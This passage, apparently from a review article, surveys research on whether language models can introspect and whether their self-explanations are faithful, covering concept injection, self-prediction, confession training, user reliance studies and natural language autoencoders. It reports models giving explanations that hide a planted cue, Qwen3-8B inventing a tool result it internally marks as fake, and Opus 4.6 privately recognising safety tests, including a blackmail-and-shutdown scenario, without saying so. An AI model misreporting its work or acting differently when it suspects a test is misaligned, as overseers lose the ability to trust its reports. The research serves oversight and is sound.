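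Detection also depended on the strength of the injection. The model usually denied noticing a weak injection, while one that was too strong let the concept dominate the reply. After a strong injection of "dust", Opus 4.1 described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and at still higher strengths models often produced garbled text. Even at strengths that worked for some concepts, the model missed others. It was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

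Assistant training also seems to affect the result. Base models, which had only been pretrained, often claimed to detect thoughts when there were none, and no base model had more successes than false alarms. Some variants that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests also gave many false alarms.

Lindsey tested whether the successes could arise because an injected vector makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and its answers did not shift towards "yes". He also tested whether the vector makes the model likely to talk about the concept, with claiming to detect a thought giving it a chance to do so. He changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could still talk about any concept, and Opus 4.1 still had a detection rate of 18 per cent over 50 trials.

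Opus 4.1 did much worse when the prompt did not explain the experiment. When asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it answered yes in 42 per cent of trials with an injection and 20 per cent of trials without one. Only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

Even a successful reply can contain invented details. Opus 4.1 compared an injection of "algorithms" to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. The experiment confirms that the model detected the injection and named the concept, but not that the comparison describes anything inside the model.

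### A false report that depends on an internal state

In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and filled in the model's reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". He did not mention injected thoughts. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually said the word was an accident.

He repeated the test, but injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the earlier sentence. Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as its own and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to judge whether it meant to say a word partly from its activations before the word appeared.

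The model's report of its intention depended on an internal state but was still false, because Lindsey had written the word. The model also invented a reason, so one reply can combine a claim based on an internal state with an explanation that has no such basis.

The injection worked best a little over halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer that was best for detecting thoughts had no such effect. This suggests that Opus 4.1 has several narrow abilities to report on itself that use different mechanisms, rather than one general ability.

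### Detecting a change and locating it

A model may notice an injection through a much simpler process than the word "introspection" suggests. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) summarise two criticisms in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. Hahami and colleagues found that when researchers ask only whether something changed, injections partly work by making the model more likely to answer "yes" in general. Singh and colleagues argue that the results are consistent with a general anomaly detector, which would respond to any unusual activity without representing what it is. Lindsey himself considers anomaly detection a possible mechanism.

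Zou and colleagues designed a task in which a tendency to say "yes" would not help. They showed a model ten labelled words or word pieces and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of its answer, so it could not use its own text as a clue. These are the results with the digits 0 to 9 as labels, where guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time:

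| Model | Correct position after a concept injection | Correct "none" without an injection | Correct position after a random injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 96.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 70.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 93.3% | 0.0% |

The random injections were vectors of the same length as the concept vectors but with no intended meaning. When given these, the models mostly answered "none" and reported a change about as rarely as they did with no injection. If they had been responding to every disturbance of that size, they would have reported a change for the random vectors as well as the concept vectors.

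But the comparison favours the concepts, because the researchers searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located best and tested 100 of these, while they did not select the random vectors. The injections were also very strong, at three to six times the length of the activations they altered. Performance depended on the digit labels too. When the researchers shuffled them, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of the trials without an injection.

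They then looked for the attention heads that produce the report by copying head outputs between runs with and without an injection. In the middle layers, they found groups of 32 "gate heads", about 3 to 4 per cent of each model's total, that affect whether the model reports a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position the model names. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to another position, that position became the most common answer, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

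To separate the two roles, the researchers set the gate heads to the outputs they produce when the injection is at one position, and the router heads to the outputs they produce when it is at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 per cent. When the researchers instead set the gate heads to their outputs from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried information about the position. A model can therefore have information about its own state and not report it, much as it can have a signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer.

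Macar, Yang and colleagues had found a similar mechanism in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). As Zou and colleagues describe it, features in early layers respond to the injection and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the default answer, "no". Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and features for familiar names suppress that default.

Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that the models located well with those they located badly. An attention head chooses what to read by matching a query vector against a key vector at each position. For the well-located concepts, the main change that injection made to the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large, but the gate heads' queries matched it 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. A model may therefore fail to report a large change in its own state because these heads are poorly aligned with that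 kind of change.

Whether this amounts to introspection depends partly on the definition. Zou and colleagues say anomaly detection can count, as long as the report is grounded and internal and the model does not translate the change directly into an answer. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own state.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

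A model has privileged access if it can learn something about itself that an observer with the same evidence could not. Li and Shi found no sign of such access in models' claims to recognise names.

Binder, Chua and colleagues tested for privileged access in *Looking Inward* (2024). As Lindsey describes the design, they fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and fine-tuned other models to predict the same behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. Without this training, only GPT-4o did better than always predicting the most common behaviour, and only barely.

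Song, Hu and Mahowald reached the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They tested whether models' judgements about language reflect their own internal knowledge of it. According to Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau's *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues found that a model's advantage in describing itself was largely explained by its being more similar to itself than to other models.

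The two studies can disagree because they compare the model with different observers. Suppose model A predicts its own behaviour correctly 70 per cent of the time, while a quite different model predicts A's behaviour correctly 55 per cent of the time and a near copy of A does so 69 per cent of the time. A's advantage is then 15 percentage points over the different model but only 1 point over the near copy.

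The choice of subject may also matter. Models trained on similar text learn much the same grammar, so a model shares most of its knowledge of grammar with other models. Its behaviour in an unusual situation may be more distinctive. Binder and colleagues also trained their models to make predictions, and the weak results beforehand suggest that the ability does not appear reliably without training.

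A model may have access to its own states even if it predicts itself no better than a near copy does. Both models could draw on their own states and arrive at the same answer, just as identical twins might each predict the other by asking what they would do themselves. But Song and colleagues, in a separate paper with Harvey Lederman, argue for a definition that would exclude such cases. Under their definition, introspection must be more reliable than any method that an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could use without using more computation.

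Lindsey prefers that definition to the looser ones he reviews. He concludes from the two lines of research that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others because they can use the concepts they have learned. He also concludes that this does not require awareness of their own processing. A model can predict what it would say by working out an answer, without inspecting how it does so.

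Concept injection avoids part of this dispute. The prompt is the same whichever concept the researcher injects, so an observer who sees only the prompt can't know which one was injected. When Opus 4.1 names the concept before any sign of it appears in its reply, the model has information that this observer lacks. An observer who could read the model's activations might be much better than the model at identifying the concept.

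### Preferences that a model learned from examples

Atkinson and colleagues studied states that a model acquires in training, rather than injected concepts, which are unlike anything that occurs in ordinary use. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters, for example between two washing machines or two hotels.

Each character had hidden weights for five attributes. The score of an option was

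score = sum of (weight × attribute value, scaled from 0 to 1)

and the model learned to choose the option with the higher score. Suppose a character has a weight of −100 for noise and 40 for room size. A hotel with values of 0.2 for noise and 0.5 for size scores −20 + 20 = 0, while one with 0.6 and 0.9 scores −60 + 36 = −24, so the character prefers the quieter hotel. The researchers set the weights at random, so common sense would not reveal them, and the training examples contained only the choices.

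In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. They then correlated its reports with the weights they inferred from its choices, where 1 would be a perfect match. After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3 32B's choices fit the hidden weights well (0.82), but its reports fit its choices poorly (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlation had risen to 0.92 for its choices and 0.83 for its reports, although it had not been trained to report its weights.

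The same training did not produce this improvement in the smaller Qwen3 models. Afterwards, the 4B and 8B models' reports were negatively correlated with their choices, and the researchers cannot explain why.

The researchers then examined where the preferences were stored. Fine-tuning had added small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to each layer and left the original weights unchanged. The researchers removed adapters from successive layers and found that the preferences were 5 to 6 layers earlier in the accurate reporter than in the inaccurate one. Perhaps the mechanisms that put information into words could access the preferences only if they were stored early enough in the network.

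One experiment tested whether the location of information inside a model affects whether the model can report it. The experiment trained Qwen3 14B, which has 40 layers and had not learned to report accurately. Its reports became much more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when later layers could change too. This is good evidence that location does affect what a model can report.

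In their last experiment, Atkinson and colleagues tried to tell models that report accurately from models that don't, without looking at the content of the reports. They added a new adapter to each of the models from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and trained it on the choices of one new character. They repeated this with other new characters and kept 32 pairs of models. In each pair, both models chose well, but the correlation between reports and choices was above 0.9 for the later model and below 0.3 for the earlier one. They then estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to the choices and how much to the reports.

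If a model uses the same learned preference to make choices and to report on them, the two sets of contributions should be similar. On a measure where 1 means they are proportional, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08, a difference of 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, the reports relied most on layer 38, but the choices relied most on layer 49.

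The researchers backed this up by switching on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of that effect.

The test works for groups of models but not for individual ones, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be right for the wrong reason. Whether the reports are about the model at all is also debatable. The model may have learned that a certain character likes quiet hotels, as it would any other fact about a character, and used that fact both to choose hotels and to report the preference.

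### Training models to report on themselves

If models can report some internal states, developers may be able to train them to report those states better. Lindsey describes earlier work by Plunkett and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini random preferences in the same way. The models could report the weights of these preferences without seeing their own choices, and training them to report made their reports more accurate.

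Li, Guo and colleagues trained models more directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), using the results of interpretability methods as the correct answers. According to Atkinson and colleagues, a model needed significantly less training data to explain itself than to explain another model. That could mean that the model has access to its own computations, or just that its own concepts best match the activations it has to explain. Song and colleagues raised the second possibility as an objection to self-prediction.

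Other training aims to make models admit faults. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to add a "confession" after its answer, a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer. When the model misbehaved in its answer, it often admitted it, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest.

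A model writes its confession with the answer still in its context, so it could find many faults by rereading, as a reviewer would. Confessions can therefore be useful without meeting the internality criterion, but they are less informative about causes that left no trace in the text.

Training can also improve a model's self-reports without giving it new access to its states. For example, the model might learn a general rule about which subjects it knows little about. Random preferences help rule this out, because no general rule would predict them. Park and colleagues used invented facts for the same purpose.

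Atkinson and colleagues' experiments suggest that training can also give a model access to the states it reports on. Their model had no examples of reports to imitate, yet its reports became accurate as its preferences moved to earlier layers. If that move made the reports accurate, developers might improve some self-reports by changing where a model stores information, without rewarding any particular report.

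Better access to its own internal states does not necessarily change what a model does. Rivera and Africa (2026), cited by Zou and colleagues, trained models to detect steering and found that detecting it and resisting it were separate abilities.

### A standard of evidence for claims about self-explanation

Most of this evidence consists of internal measurements that are what we would expect if a model's report drew on the state it describes. Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that such measurements are not enough, because each could look the same even if that particular state played no part in the report.

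He gave models multiple-choice questions and added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. With this cue, three models chose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. When he asked them to explain their answers, two of the three mentioned the expert in under 2 per cent of explanations, and the other did in 6.4 per cent. But a model could use the cue internally while writing an explanation that omits it, so he looked for the cue's influence on the computation that produces the explanation.

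His standard is to repeat each intervention with a control that is as similar as possible but has lost the information in question:

specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control

He applied it to three common kinds of evidence:

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Another possible reason | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | They matter for any text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers | The top components had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, below the required 2 |
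| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation's predicted next word | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue | The effect was 0.194 with the original cue and 0.189 with the other |
| A direction in the activations reveals which option the cue named | The information is present but unused | A direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels | In Llama 3.2 3B, the control reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect |

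The Llama result shows why the choice of control matters. The direction predicted the cue almost perfectly, and changing the activations along it had a larger effect than changing them along random directions of a typical kind. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels, which carried no information about which option the cue named, produced most of that effect. Without the shuffled-label control, a researcher could have concluded that the explanation used the cue.

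A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed one version of the test. However, the real intervention changed its activations about 3 to 12 times as much as the controls did, which could explain the larger effect. Eftekharizadeh reports both facts and leaves his criterion unchanged.

A result has to meet this standard before it can support the claim that an explanation uses a piece of information, but meeting it does not prove the claim. A result that fails shows only that this route is "not established", since the model could use the information in a way the experiment did not test.

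Atkinson and colleagues' last experiment would need a further control to meet this standard. They want to show that choices and reports draw on the same learned preference. The accurate reporters used more of the same weights for both tasks, but some of those weights might be needed whatever the preference, for example to read a hotel description. There is a hint of this in their data, because even randomly chosen parts of the adapter recovered more of the other task in the accurate reporters.

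The inaccurate reporters are not a close enough control because they were all built on the model from step 1,000, while the accurate ones were all built on the model from step 3,000. The two groups therefore differ in everything the model learned in between. A closer control would use adapters trained on the later model with the same questions but shuffled choices, leaving no consistent preference to learn. If their similarity scores were also around 0.34, the measure would reflect something about the later model or the task, but scores of about 0.08 would make the case for a shared preference much stronger.

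## What a model's explanation can be relied on for

Researchers can test a self-report by changing the state it describes. A user who asks a chatbot for its reasons usually has only the reply. By itself, that reply is weak evidence of how the answer arose, for three reasons:

1. The process that writes an explanation can differ from the process that produced the answer.
2. When researchers compared the two, they often found a mismatch.
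3. The text of an explanation does not show whether it is one of the accurate ones.

Each claim faces a serious objection, and the objections limit how far a user should take the distrust.

### Objections to the argument for distrust

When a model explains an answer it has already given, it runs a further computation over the conversation so far. Attention could carry forward whatever produced the answer, but Eftekharizadeh points out that nothing guarantees this. The best reason to trust such explanations anyway is that some self-reports do draw on the states they describe. Qwen3 32B, for example, learned to report the preferences behind its choices. But it was already choosing well when its reports were still poor, so a user could not have judged from good choices alone whether to believe the reports.

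The evidence of mismatches between a model's explanation and what it did comes from cases that researchers picked or built, such as Haiku's sum and the prompts with planted hints. Explanations may therefore be more accurate in ordinary use than in these tests. The tools for looking inside a model also give only a partial view, and Barez and colleagues say it is not clear that they are sufficient for the failures that matter most to safety.

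Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer good evidence that they are at least informative. In their test, a second model predicts the first one's answers with and without its explanation. They planted no hints and took their questions from seven existing datasets. In one task, the first model decided whether a patient had heart disease, and the second predicted its decision about a patient who differed in at most two features. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

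gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain would be 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues attribute this partly to self-knowledge, although explanations from a near copy of the model might have helped as much.

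In the same experiment, roughly 5 to 15 per cent of a model's explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

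Nothing in GPT-5.2's first explanation would have made a reader suspicious. The swap exposed the mismatch because it added a second question and a second answer. The main objection to the claim that text does not reveal which explanations are accurate is that consistency tests like this one can expose such mismatches. Users can therefore do better than reading one explanation, but the claim still holds for a single explanation read on its own.

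Human explanations have the same limitation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes experiments in which psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice. The psychologists sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for the explanation. Many people did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The psychologists later compared the wording of these explanations with that of genuine ones and found few systematic differences. They knew which explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choices.

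### Four kinds of reliance

How much this matters depends on what the user needs. Suppose a user asks whether 1,001 is a prime number. The model says that it is not, adds that it is certain, and explains that 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. The user could rely on this reply in four ways:

- on the answer, by treating 1,001 as not prime
- on the stated confidence, by deciding not to check any further
- on the explanation as a justification, by doing the multiplication
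- on the explanation as a causal history, by concluding that the model found the answer through these factors

Suppose a model says that 1,001 is not prime because 7 × 11 is 77 and 77 × 13 is 1,001. This explanation proves the answer, since it shows that 1,001 has divisors other than 1 and itself. The model may have reached the answer another way, by remembering a sentence about 1,001 or by guessing, because most numbers of that size are not prime. The proof is sound in either case because its validity depends only on its steps. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines an explanation as an account of why an answer is correct, which need not be why the model gave it.

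An explanation can also accurately describe what caused an answer without giving any reason to believe it. If a model's explanation for choosing option B is that the user seemed to prefer it, that may be what happened, but the user's preference is not evidence that B is correct.

The argument for distrusting a model's explanation applies when the reader needs to know what caused the model's answer. A bank, for example, may want to know whether a model rejected a loan because of the applicant's age, and a list of sound financial reasons would not settle that. A student checking a proof needs only the justification, and does not have to trust the model if they can check every step.

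### How much "I am sure" adds

Stated confidence is useful only if a model expresses it less often when it is wrong. Here is an example with invented numbers. A model gets 70 per cent of its answers right. It says "I am sure" with 95 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right, and it says it is sure of 665 of those. The other 300 are wrong, and it says it is sure of 240 of them. The chance that an answer is right, given that the model says it is sure, is

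665 ÷ (665 + 240) ≈ 0.73

The phrase has raised the chance by only about 3 percentage points. Now suppose the model says it is sure of just 20 per cent of its wrong answers, which is 60 of them:

665 ÷ (665 + 60) ≈ 0.92

The model treats its right answers the same way in both cases, and a single reply would look the same to the user. To judge how reliable the phrase is, the user needs a record of how often the model expressed certainty and was wrong, preferably on similar questions.

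In the first case, a user learns more when the phrase is missing. Thirty-five of the 95 answers without it are right, so the chance of a right answer falls from 70 to about 37 per cent.

Real models can be close to that first case. In Park and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash claimed to know almost every answer. Even if it had claimed to know every answer it got right, such a claim would have raised the chance that an answer was right only from about 93 to 96 per cent.

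### Whether explanations make people accept wrong answers

If a model can write an equally convincing explanation for a right and a wrong answer, seeing one should not make a reader more confident in the answer. Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 308 adults in the United States to test whether it does.

The participants answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional system called Theta. The response was right or wrong and came with or without an explanation and links to sources. The researchers generated the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend and asking why it was correct, so none of them could accurately describe how Theta reached its answer.

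| Theta's response contained | Participants who accepted a right answer | Participants who accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Without sources, participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so they could not tell right answers from wrong ones by reading it. Explanations also made them much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

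When answers came without an explanation, participants accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions on which people did worse than guessing in a pilot study. The effect may be larger or smaller for easier questions.

Explanations can help when they give readers a way to check them. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to the one about Brazil, the country has more than two thirds of the continent's population, but the figures it included, about 213 million out of 430 million, work out to roughly half. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

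*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect depends on the task. In one study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37.0 per cent right alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heat map of the image. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not make them more accurate.

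In another study, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that 60 per cent of ChatGPT-5's answers were right. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5 per cent. When ChatGPT-5 was wrong, people who saw its explanations found the right answer 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for those who saw only its answers.

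One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, so people could use the explanation as a justification. However, each group had only 20 people, and even those given explanations failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

### Ways to check a reply

Readers can check an answer and the factual claims in its justification against outside sources, but this doesn't show how the model reached the answer. Checking also requires opening the sources, and participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the cases where there was one. Those links were real and relevant, but Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which ChatGPT invented its sources.

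Asking a model the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, can reveal that it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so at least two were wrong. Agreement is less informative, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Repetition also doesn't test whether a model's account of how it reached an answer is true. For example, Haiku could describe carrying the one in every conversation without ever having done so.

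A user without access to a model's internals can test its account of what caused an answer by running a simple version of the changed-hint test, such as asking again without mentioning their own guess. Answers also vary by chance, so the user should try each version several times. The test covers only the influences the user thinks to change, and an unchanged answer does not prove that the stated reasons were the real ones.

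Probes need access to a model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots do not have. Probes can flag many unsupported answers, but they miss many confident mistakes about famous subjects, and each probe detects only the property its designer chose. A newer approach avoids this last limit by translating activations into ordinary English.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published such a method, the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the model they want to study:

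1. A "verbalizer" receives one activation vector from the original model and writes a short description of it.
2. A "reconstructor" receives only that description and tries to produce the original vector.

Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructed vector is close to the original. The researchers measured how much of the variation between activations the reconstruction captures, on a scale where 0 is no better than always producing the average vector and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

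This objective does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. They are in readable English because the verbalizer is first trained to imitate summaries written by Claude, and is then penalized for moving too far from that style.

The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, it declined to do so and never mentioned that it might be in a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

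Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured test awareness by generating descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each response. A response counted as test-aware if any of its 50 descriptions indicated awareness of being tested. More than 5 per cent of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned being tested in its text. The rate was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent in real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

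No one can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure responded to changes that should affect that belief. The measure was generally higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered the model away from it. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

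Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only that a prompt looks artificial would respond the same way. The checks are good evidence that something inside Opus 4.6 distinguishes tests from real use, but not that the model believes it is being tested. The percentages also don't measure the strength of any such belief. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because a random sample of 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

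### Errors in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer itself often hallucinates, making false claims about the text the model was reading, and that it did so at roughly the same rate throughout training. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, its descriptions were right about general topics about 64 per cent of the time, but about specific quotations or numbers only 24 per cent of the time. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, and these figures don't include them.

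Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise looking for themes that recur across several tokens and confirming them by another method. They did this for a case in which Opus 4.6 used a faulty tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this.

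Better reconstruction would not necessarily make the descriptions more truthful. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that links a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

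Results from a closely related method suggest that a description can identify a model's internal state very well and still leave out or distort what that state represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but that simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

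The verbalizer may also just be guessing at the surrounding text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The verbalizers, which had not been trained on these models, named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. When models with different secrets processed the same text, the descriptions differed to match the secrets, so the verbalizers must have drawn on the activations.

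In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce the false claims by adding a short final stage of training. In this stage, another model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but continuing the same training for longer made the descriptions vague.

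Researchers gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the result as fake while presenting it as real. Because the test included only invented results, it does not show how often similar phrases would appear when the model reports a result honestly.

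Another of their tests checked whether the autoencoder's description could show what caused a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B saw 30 questions with a black square beside each right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When it got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square to find out whether the square had caused the error. A judge then tried to determine the same thing from the description alone. The researchers' changes to the method improved results on most of their other tests but not on this one, and longer training didn't help either.

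Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Removing a hint from the prompt and running the model again is still a more reliable way to find out whether the hint changed the answer.
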